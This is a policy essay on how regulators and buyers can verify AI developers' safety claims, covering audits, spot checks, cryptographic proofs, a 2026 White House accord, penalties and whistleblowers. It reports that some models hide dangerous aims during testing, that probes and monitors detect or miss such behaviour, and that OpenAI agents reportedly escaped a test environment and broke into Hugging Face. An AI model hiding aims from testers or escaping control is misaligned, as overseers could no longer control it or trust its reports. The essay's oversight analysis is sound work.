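Duflo and colleagues made the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test the changes separately, and some would probably fail alone. For example, if a central fund paid the auditors but the plants still chose them, a lenient auditor would still win more work. There are hints about the effects of two of the changes, though not from randomised comparisons. Auditors' readings rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, and auditors who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate, even at plants under the old system.

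Gujarat already had rules for auditors that seemed strict. An auditor could lose its licence for filing a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These rules achieved little, probably because hardly anyone repeated the auditors' measurements. An AI law that bans conflicts of interest and makes developers rotate their auditors could fail for the same reason.

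### Replacing the person who reports

Chinese city officials also had reasons to make their air look clean. In 2014 China began introducing automatic monitors, which revealed how much officials had under-reported pollution, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022).

Cities switched to the monitors on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) makes 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after a switch. A new monitor does not make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump suggests that the earlier figures were too low. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, rose by 35 per cent and stayed up. If the monitors were accurate, the old reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

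People also began searching online more for face masks and air filters, so the false figures had probably led them to protect themselves too little. In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues add that under-reporting was worse in poorer and dirtier cities.

Automation changed who controlled the figures and, at the same time, how they were measured, so we can't tell how much of the 35 per cent jump came from officials having altered numbers and how much from older methods having measured badly.

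In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and none of the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection from both halves. The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or bank, had also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. The earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income, but had no effect on income that third parties reported.

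People were not randomly assigned a type of income, so any other differences between shopkeepers and salaried staff could explain part of the gap. Such differences are less likely to explain the response to the letters, because the letters, like the audits, were assigned at random.

AI regulators can borrow methods from both countries. If a log goes straight from a developer's servers to the regulator, staff have less opportunity to edit it beforehand. A regulator can also ask outside companies for records they already hold. If a developer says that a security firm spent 120 hours attacking its chatbot, the firm's invoice should show 120 hours. If it says that it ran a large automated test in March, its cloud provider's bill should show the computing time.

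The outsider must have little to gain from supporting a false answer. A bank has no obvious reason to hide a customer's interest payments, but a security firm that hopes for more work from the developer has some reason to support a false answer. Logs have a different weakness, because somebody has to decide which chatbot conversations count as misuse, and that person may work for the developer. A particle monitor, by contrast, measures something physical in an agreed unit.

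### What each kind of check can confirm

Suppose the town now wants to check developer B's answers. B said an outside firm spent 120 hours attacking version 3.4 of its chatbot and found four faults that exposed residents' records. B said it had since fixed and retested three of them.

| Check | What it could confirm | How a wrong answer could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | B's answers match a dated test report | The report is wrong, or B withheld a second one |
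| Interviews | Who did the testing and what worried them | Staff misremember or protect their employer |
| Re-running tests | The three repaired faults no longer expose records | B supplies a different version from the one on sale |
| Access to internal systems | What the full test logs contain, and who can copy the weights | The auditor doesn't know where to look |
| Random spot checks | Roughly how many of B's answers are wrong | The sample misses the false ones |
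| Continuous monitoring | Whether B has changed the system since the audit | The monitor does not recognise the problem |

Document review is the cheapest check, and it can still expose a company like the defence contractor MORSECORP, which had no consolidated security plan. But documents are the easiest evidence to prepare for an auditor. An auditor who reads only the files B selects gets little evidence that is independent of B's self-assessment.

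Interviews work best when the auditor talks to the testers without their manager present. The testers may point the auditor to a log that nobody had mentioned. Interviews are weak evidence by themselves, because B's staff can be sincerely mistaken, like the compliance manager who believed an outdated shutdown procedure was still current.

Re-running a test checks the system directly, but only for the behaviour tested. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model which hides a dangerous aim during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. Tests can therefore show that a capability is present, or measure bias and robustness within stated bounds, but they can't show that a model has no hidden aim.

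Auditors with access to a model's internal workings may get further. They can use a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern, such as deception, in the model's internal activity while it answers. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which such probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones.

Those rates are impressive but would still leave an auditor with a lot of work. If 100 of a model's 100,000 answers were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 of them would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. Seth and Sankarapu, who work at the AI company Lexsi Labs, do not think such methods are mature enough to settle the question. They propose that developers extend their voluntary arrangements with outside testers to include the access needed for probes and similar methods.

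Access to internal systems is also the best way to find omissions. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in while assembling transcripts for METR, and testing the public model would not have revealed it. Developers reasonably worry that an auditor's laptop could leak the weights or details of an unfixed security fault. A developer can address some of these worries by letting a few named auditors read the material on its premises.

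Random spot checks can save money. Suppose B gives 40 answers, four of them false, and an auditor checks eight at random. The auditor has a 61 per cent chance of finding at least one false answer. If only one answer were false, the chance would be 20 per cent. Spot checks are therefore better at exposing a developer that gets many answers wrong than at catching a single important lie. The town should always check the answers that could change its decision, plus a random sample of the rest.

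B should know that the auditor will spot-check some answers but not which ones. In Gujarat, auditors knew that one in five readings would be repeated but didn't know which. If the town gave B a week's notice of its eight questions, B could correct those eight records, and the town would learn little about the other 32.

Monitoring helps because the other checks can produce correct findings that soon go out of date. An auditor may confirm on Monday that B's filter works, and B may change it on Thursday. An automatic alert for changes to the filter is fairly easy to build, but a monitor for misbehaviour by the model is much harder. Anthropic found that one of its own newer methods would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in.

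Repeat measurement also works better for some questions than for others. Two engineers who measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, so Gujarat could fairly tie an auditor's pay to how closely the two readings matched, but AI auditors may honestly disagree about whether 120 hours of testing was adequate. A regulator could pay auditors for accuracy on dates, versions and test results, but if it also paid them for agreeing on matters of judgement, they might learn to guess what the second auditor would think.

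### How much assurance an audit gives

Two audits of the same developer can differ greatly in depth, and a buyer who sees the word "audited" in a sales document can't tell how deep the audit went. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

At AAL-1, which corresponds to current best practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. An AAL-1 audit of B might confirm that version 3.4 withstood a set of attacks, while an AAL-2 audit might also reveal that B usually releases updates without repeating those attacks.

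Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally out of reach for now, and call for research and pilots to make them achievable. At AAL-4, the top level, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Developers therefore cannot currently buy an audit that rules out deliberate deception. A regulator that worries more about lying than about mistakes will have to rely partly on other protections, such as penalties and whistleblowers.

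The levels describe how thoroughly the auditor investigated, so a company could do badly in an AAL-2 audit and still advertise that it had undergone the more demanding process. Readers therefore need the findings along with the level. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors send the full report to the board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public receives a summary or a redacted version. They also propose that findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, for example because the company has released a new model.

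More than 40 people contributed to the proposal, and several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI. These organisations could gain influence or income if outside audits became standard. The contributors' admission that the top two levels are not yet feasible is more persuasive because it limits what these organisations can sell.

### Proving that a stated test ran on a stated model

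Cryptography can replace some of the trust in the auditor. For example, B might want to prove, without showing anyone the weights, that version 3.4 and no other version achieved a certain test result.

B starts by computing a fingerprint of the model, a short code derived from all the numbers in its file. Changing even one number changes the code, and nobody can feasibly build a different model with the same code. Before the test, B publishes this fingerprint and a fingerprint of the test questions, perhaps keeping the questions themselves secret until later.

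B must then show that the fingerprinted model produced the result. One method uses secure hardware, a sealed-off part of a chip that runs the test and signs a statement containing both fingerprints and the score. Anyone who trusts the chip's manufacturer can verify the signature. However, researchers with physical access to this kind of hardware have extracted secret keys by tampering with it, and a developer that runs the test in its own data centre has plenty of opportunity to do the same.

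The other method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing anything about its secret inputs, in this case the model's weights. The reader does not have to trust a chip or an auditor, but producing the proof takes far more computing power than running the test, so the method is hard to use on very large models.

Either method could have prevented the confusion over which version of Llama 4 Maverick had earned its ranking. Anyone with the downloadable model could have computed its fingerprint and seen that it did not match the ranked version's. Customers who use a chatbot over the internet can't do this because they never receive the weights, so they would need proof that the service runs the fingerprinted model with the same filters and instructions.

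B's answer can be misleading even if its proof is perfect. B could run ten tests and publish the proof for only the best one, choose a test that any chatbot would pass, or train the model on the questions beforehand. To prevent this, an outsider has to choose the test, keep the questions secret and require a result for every test on an agreed list. Technical proof is therefore most useful to an auditor who has already decided what to measure and wants to confirm that the developer did not swap the model.

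### The White House Accord in December 2026

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 sets out four layers of control. Each company should have controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

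The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on dates at a meeting with officials in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

| What each company should have | By when |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team watching over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
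| A public timetable for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic in-house standards that those controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent directors, if possible | 31 January 2027 |

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The promise about the board is also weaker than the others. In the White House statement, which Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "aim" to hold the meeting.

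Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. The accord is weaker than that system in one respect, because its auditors report to a committee of the company's board, whereas Gujarat's had to send their reports to the state regulator. Neither Mascellino's account nor the published deadlines mention any duty to tell the public or the government what the auditors find.

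The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Those standards are internal, so unless the companies agree on common ones, each auditor may judge its client against rules the client wrote. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could eventually solve this.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, likewise summed up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and self-police. California came closer to compulsory checks with SB-1047, which Seth and Sankarapu recount would have required a third party to assess safety. The governor vetoed it, and its replacement, SB-53, relies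 on disclosure and incident reports instead.

The accord also does not define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who may do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her example is a firm that audits controls it helped to design. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, and reports that state what the auditor left out.

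Another technology auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and established audit firms would benefit from rules that keep out cheaper competitors. Their complaint is still fair, because audit prices in Gujarat had fallen below the cost of taking the measurements, which is the kind of undercutting the second auditor fears.

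Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm, shows why the definition matters. Anthropic has chosen Accenture for outside safety evaluations, according to *Accenture as an AI referee?* (claudenews, 2026), a blog post about an Engadget article. The evaluators are to watch models during training and speak directly to employees, which is unusually deep access. But the scope and reporting procedure were still undecided in September, and Accenture makes its money by helping businesses adopt technology, including AI. This account is second-hand and doesn't establish whether Accenture will also be Anthropic's auditor under the accord.

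### Objections to outside audits

Gujarat may be a poor guide to frontier AI, because its auditors were small firms doing cheap work and the regulator barely read their reports. A famous audit firm has a reputation to protect, and an AI company may prefer a strict auditor because customers will believe a strict one. By Grossman's reasoning, a good developer benefits from proof that buyers can trust. But an auditor's reputation suffers only if outsiders can read its reports and later discover what it missed, so a lenient auditor risks little if the accord's reports stay with the boards.

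Regulators can reduce auditors' dependence on the developers they audit in several ways. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. A government could go further and follow Gujarat's example by charging developers a fee, assigning auditors from an approved list and paying a second team to repeat a fifth of the work. Developers could then no longer reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it the next year, even if the list held only four firms.

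A shortage of auditors is the most serious practical problem, as the Pentagon found before it suspended its outside cybersecurity audits. Stricter independence rules make the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Desai adds that testing a model and auditing a company's controls require different skills, and that being able to do one does not automatically qualify someone to assess everything. Teams drawn from several organisations could combine both sets of skills.

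The shortage affects some regulators much more than others. Auditing six frontier companies would take perhaps a few dozen experts. A regulator with 5,000 chatbot vendors and staff for 100 audits a year would reach 2 per cent of them annually. If it chose vendors at random, each would have about a 10 per cent chance of being audited in five years. That regulator should focus most of its audits on vendors whose systems handle sensitive records, and choose a few others at random so that no vendor can be sure of avoiding an audit.

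Some critics doubt that auditors know how to test AI. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a strong objection to having auditors certify that a model is safe. It is much weaker when auditors only confirm which version the developer tested, for how long, and whether a known fault can still be triggered, which is the kind of check most of the town's questions need. Auditors can show which claims they were able to check by marking each one as confirmed, contradicted or currently impossible to test. Without those labels, an auditor's approval could make buyers more trusting than the developer's word alone did.

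Small developers object most to the cost of verification. Gujarat's fixed audit fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying, though the earlier audits had provided very little information. Desai warns that smaller firms will avoid assurance if it becomes too expensive. A regulator can limit the burden by requiring deep audits only where a failure would do serious harm and using document review and spot checks elsewhere. It could also let several customers rely on a single audit of the same chatbot version, so that fifty towns do not each pay for one.

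Audits produce information that other people must act on (Diakopoulos, 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*), so even an honest and expert audit changes nothing by itself. Gujarat's regulator could act, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the study. Under the accord, an auditor who finds a broken control tells the board committee and leaves the repair to the company.

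## Penalties, whistleblowers and leniency for self-reported failures

A developer whose false answer is discovered is unlikely to be more careful next time if it suffers no consequences. A company that cares only about money will give a false answer when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, gave itself a perfect cybersecurity score, but government assessors gave it -170. It settled for $507,144. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) notes that $253,572 of this was restitution, so the company paid twice the restitution amount. Nobody has established that LOGZONE lied. But suppose another contractor did lie, gained exactly the restitution amount, and would settle on the same terms if caught. It would profit on average unless the chance of detection was at least 50 per cent. If it instead lost at trial, it would normally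 owe triple damages, which lowers the threshold to one third.

Restitution is only one guess at the gain. LOGZONE received $682,193 under its two Navy contracts, and the threshold depends heavily on how much of that money is counted as gain.

| What the contractor gained | Threshold if it pays double ($507,144) | Threshold if it pays triple ($760,716) |
|---|---|---|
| A 10 per cent profit on the contracts ($68,219) | 13% | 9% |
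| The restitution ($253,572) | 50% | 33% |
| Everything it received ($682,193) | Lying pays even if detection is certain | 90% |

The bottom row is an extreme case, since a contractor has to spend money to do the work. The top row does not include whatever the contractor saved by not installing the controls.

The sum also omits legal fees, lost customers and the government's power to bar a company from federal contracts. For a firm that depends on Navy work, being barred could cost far more than the fine. However, a penalty that may be years away is less of a deterrent.

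### The False Claims Act

LOGZONE settled under the False Claims Act, the main US law against cheating the federal government. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim.

"Knowingly" here covers people who know that a claim is false, deliberately avoid finding out, or recklessly disregard whether it is true. The government does not have to prove an intent to defraud. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that whether a defendant acted knowingly depends on what it believed, so a company can't escape liability by having its lawyers come up with an innocent reading of the rule afterwards.

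If the compliance manager who answered yes to a shutdown question had made ordinary checks but trusted an outdated procedure, her answer would be an honest mistake and the Act would not apply to her company. If she had signed without opening an engineer's emailed warning, the company could be liable. Without this rule, companies would be safest having their attestations signed by someone who never asks questions.

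The Act covers a false score only if someone also claims federal money and the falsehood is important to the decision to pay. The Department of Justice alleged that LOGZONE had claimed payment under contracts that required the missing controls. A town buying a chatbot with its own money would have to rely on state law or its contract. It can strengthen its position by writing the developer's answers into the contract as a condition of payment.

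Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, normally 15 to 25 per cent if the government takes over the case and 25 to 30 per cent if it doesn't. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000, or 18.5 per cent of the $4.6 million settlement. Arnold & Porter found no mention of a whistleblower in the LOGZONE settlement.

Settlements can be more than 25 times as large as LOGZONE's. Two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million over alleged cybersecurity failures, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with LOGZONE Over Cybersecurity Deficiencies* (2026).

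### What AI laws attach to a false statement

The newer AI laws punish some false statements whether or not the government has bought anything.

| Law | Statements covered | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about following the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
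| New York's RAISE Act | False or misleading statements about frontier safety | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to national authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | The same kinds of reply to the European Commission from providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | In force since August 2026 |

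SB 53 exempts false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a company that never checked whether its statement was true cannot rely on sincerity alone. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists this exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

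According to Mayer Brown (2025), the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer. But the penalty clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* covers only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller one can break the rule without facing the fine. For a large developer, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. If a false statement brought forward a release and earned the developer $5 million, it would profit even if it were certain to be caught, unless the Attorney General, the only party who can sue, could prove several violations.

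The EU's fines can be larger because they are set as a percentage of turnover. Under Article 99, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €100 million, though for small firms the cap is the fixed amount or the percentage, whichever is lower. The weakness of these clauses is that they cover only replies to an authority, so a misleading model card on a company's website falls outside them until an official asks about it.

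The AI Act also lets authorities fine a provider that classified its system as outside the high-risk rules to avoid them. This power will be relevant to the self-declared exemptions in the EU database once the high-risk requirements apply in December 2027. An authority will have to show why the provider misclassified its system, which is difficult if the only evidence is the exemption condition the provider ticked.

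American regulators have so far relied more on existing laws than on new ones. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the Securities and Exchange Commission a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, took action against Workado for advertising its AI-text detector as 98 per cent accurate. The commission said that testing put the tool's accuracy at 53 per cent on general text. It also accused IntelliVision of claiming to have trained its facial recognition software on millions of faces when it had used images of about 100,000 people. Neither Workado nor IntelliVision had to pay a fine, but both accepted orders restricting what they may claim.

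All these companies had made claims that an investigator could check against a record or a test. It would have been much harder to prosecute them for saying "We take safety seriously." Larger developers may be next. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports of a widening Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and others.

### Alleged breaches so far

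The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were required only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

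Neither this case nor any other seems to have led to a fine under SB 53. The company wrote the rule, found its own wording unclear and then interpreted it. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the company's reading was wrong and, for a false-statement charge, that no reasonable person could have held it.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI on other grounds. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Bonta served a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and filed suit on 16 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition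 Law and public nuisance law.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI told his investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also complains that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

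OpenAI disputes this account. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson says that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the dispute.

Anyone who relied on OpenAI's published count of 27 incidents would have known about roughly a third of the 80 at most, and it took an investigator with legal powers to get the larger number. The gap does not by itself prove deception. OpenAI may have left out minor incidents or still been investigating some. It also says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it. If so, an earlier assurance could have been sincere but wrong.

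The suit seeks up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the maximum would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Courts can instead count each misleading communication as a violation. After an appeal, Johnson & Johnson owed California $302 million for thousands of misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants. Bonta also wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. Both could matter more than the fines.

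Other states have sued OpenAI, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's suit has ten counts, including four for deceptive and unfair practices and one for fraudulent misrepresentation, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company falsely assured users that its product was safe.

### Insiders as a check

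Employees can know things that no test of the finished model will reveal, such as which failed result the company left out of a report. They may also have evidence of whether the person signing knew that an answer was false.

Insiders also raise the chance of detection. Suppose ten employees know that an answer is false, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 40 per cent. If the gain from the lie equals the restitution, that would make the lie unprofitable under triple damages but not under double. If fear of dismissal cut each employee's chance of reporting to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one report would fall to about 10 per cent.

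Rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. False Claims Act rewards are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, but the industry also differs in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties.

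SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not reward them. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins. An engineer in another department who discovers a false statement may not qualify, and lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to the National Law Review. But the legal remedies are weak for someone risking a very well-paid job. An employee who sues under these protections can win only court orders and legal fees, Regulatory Oversight (2025) notes.

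A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell a protected disclosure from a breach of confidence. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Press reports of the dismissals, including Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), had appeared by 2 October 2026. A week later, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

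The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

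Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not published what the three shared or which policies it thinks they broke. A company needs to stop staff from passing on model weights or details of unfixed security holes, even to a friendly auditor. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the researchers' fear that the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement could be justified. Employees who don't know what they are allowed to say will probably say less than the rules permit, so an auditor who interviews them will learn less.

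SB 53 might not have helped, because it protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to private evaluators such as METR. A regulator that relies on outside auditors could protect reports to them as well. It could also require the developer and auditor to agree in writing, before work starts, on what staff may show the auditor and who decides doubtful cases.

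Insiders can be wrong. They may see only part of a project, bear a grudge or hope for a reward, so an auditor should use a tip to decide which records to open. From 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen, California's Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of employees' reports, which will give the public some idea of how many there are.

### Leniency for owning up

MORSECORP left its inflated score in place for eleven months after a consultant told it that the score was wrong. Once a company knows about such an error, a heavy penalty does not help and may make the company less willing to admit it, since admitting it would trigger the penalty. Leniency is meant to encourage companies to come forward during that period.

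Kaplow and Shavell (1994) set out the standard argument for leniency in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Suppose a developer earns €50,000 by falsely answering yes on a questionnaire, and faces a 20 per cent chance of detection and a €300,000 fine. The expected fine is €60,000. If the developer can instead pay €55,000 by reporting itself before anyone investigates, confessing costs less than staying silent but more than the lie earned, so nobody gains by lying and then confessing. The regulator learns the truth and can focus its investigators on companies that have not come forward.

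The range between those figures is narrow. If the chance of detection were 10 per cent, the expected fine would be €30,000. No discount could then both make confession attractive and take away the profit from lying, so leniency can't replace inspections.

The False Claims Act also offers a discount for self-reporting, but by this reasoning it is a weak incentive. A company that reports itself within 30 days of learning the facts, and cooperates before any case has begun, may owe double damages instead of triple. If it would owe triple when caught, reporting costs less on average than staying silent only if the chance of detection is above two thirds. LOGZONE settled for double damages after government assessors had found its problem. Prosecutors can offer a company that comes forward better terms than the Act does, as long as the government recovers its full losses, but the company can't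 be sure of getting them when it decides whether to report.

The best evidence on leniency comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it promptly and fixes it can avoid the punitive part of the fine, though the agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. The agency also inspected them less afterwards, which their improvement seemed to justify.

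Those facilities chose to come forward, so some may have been improving anyway. In an earlier study, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, which suggests that companies report when they expect scrutiny. Pfaff and Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the violations companies reported were typically minor, such as paperwork failures. An AI regulator that offered leniency might likewise receive many reports of late forms and few of serious failures, such as a model escaping its test environment. It could reduce penalties most when developers report serious failures, and not at all when a developer reports a trivial failure while knowingly withholding a serious one.

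### Whether liability makes answers vaguer

Companies can respond to fines for false statements by saying less, and evidence from the stock market suggests that they do. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined 827 lawsuits over companies' disclosures and found that the companies gave investors less information afterwards. Protection from lawsuits seems to have the opposite effect. After a 1995 US law protected companies' forecasts from some lawsuits, high-technology firms issued more of them, according to *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001).

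SB 53 may encourage vague commitments, because it fines large developers for breaking their own frameworks. A company that promises to test every model for 200 hours takes on a legal risk that it could almost entirely avoid by promising "appropriate" testing instead. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives other developers little reason to write clearer frameworks.

The objection is strongest against rules that let developers choose their own words. It is weaker if the regulator asks which version the developer tested, on what date and for how many hours, and counts "appropriate testing" as no answer. The developer must then either give facts that someone can check or leave a blank that buyers can see. Lawyers may still advise leaving the blank, so doing so must have a consequence, such as losing the contract or permission to release the model.

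A regulator can also vary liability by type of question. It might impose heavy fines for false dates and test results, but protect estimates that the developer labels as estimates and supports with its reasoning. A developer that answers "we don't know" should face no penalty for dishonesty, although the buyer may still decline to buy. A developer that corrects an answer soon after finding it was wrong should pay much less than one that waits for a subpoena.

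## Deciding how much weight a completed self-assessment can bear

An investigation may expose a false answer years later, but a buyer with a completed form has to decide much sooner. Suppose the town that wants a housing-benefit chatbot receives a standard 20-question form, which the town did not write, from a third bidder, developer C. The company, its answers and the error rates used to judge them are invented.

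The town still has to decide whether to connect the chatbot to residents' records. The question that matters most for that decision is whether C's staff can cut off the chatbot's access to the records within ten minutes, and C answered yes.

### Sorting the answers

Before asking whether any answer is true, an official sorts all 20 into four groups.

| Group | Answers | Example from C's form | What the town does next |
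|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 3 | Nothing on who tested the chatbot | Asks why |
| Vague | 5 | "We take a risk-based approach to monitoring" | Asks for a fact, such as who reads the alerts |
| Checkable | 10 | "Yes", staff can cut off access within ten minutes | Estimates how likely the answer is to be true |
| Checked | 2 | Data stays in the EU, with an auditor's letter | Confirms that the letter covers the version on sale |

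A blank answer is different from a no. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of AI agents and their safety features, uses "None found" where there is no public information and "None" where a feature is confirmed absent. C may have left the question about testers blank because nobody tested the chatbot or because the salesperson filling in the form didn't know, and the town has to ask to find out which.

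An answer belongs in the checked group only if someone other than C has examined the evidence for it. Confidence in the other answers starts low, as it does for defence contractors' own scores, even if C has a good reputation.

### What a yes is worth

Suppose 100 developers answer the question about cutting off access. Forty have the control, and 38 of them (95 per cent) say yes. Of the 60 that lack it, 36 (60 per cent) also say yes. Only 38 of the 74 yeses are true, so a yes raises the probability that a developer has the control from 40 to only 51 per cent.

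If the false-yes rate were 10 per cent, only six of the 60 would say yes. Of the 44 yeses in total, 38 would be true, so a yes would raise the probability to 86 per cent.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same results:

Probability of the control after a yes = (p × t) ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of developers that have the control, t is the share of those that say yes, and f is the false-yes rate.

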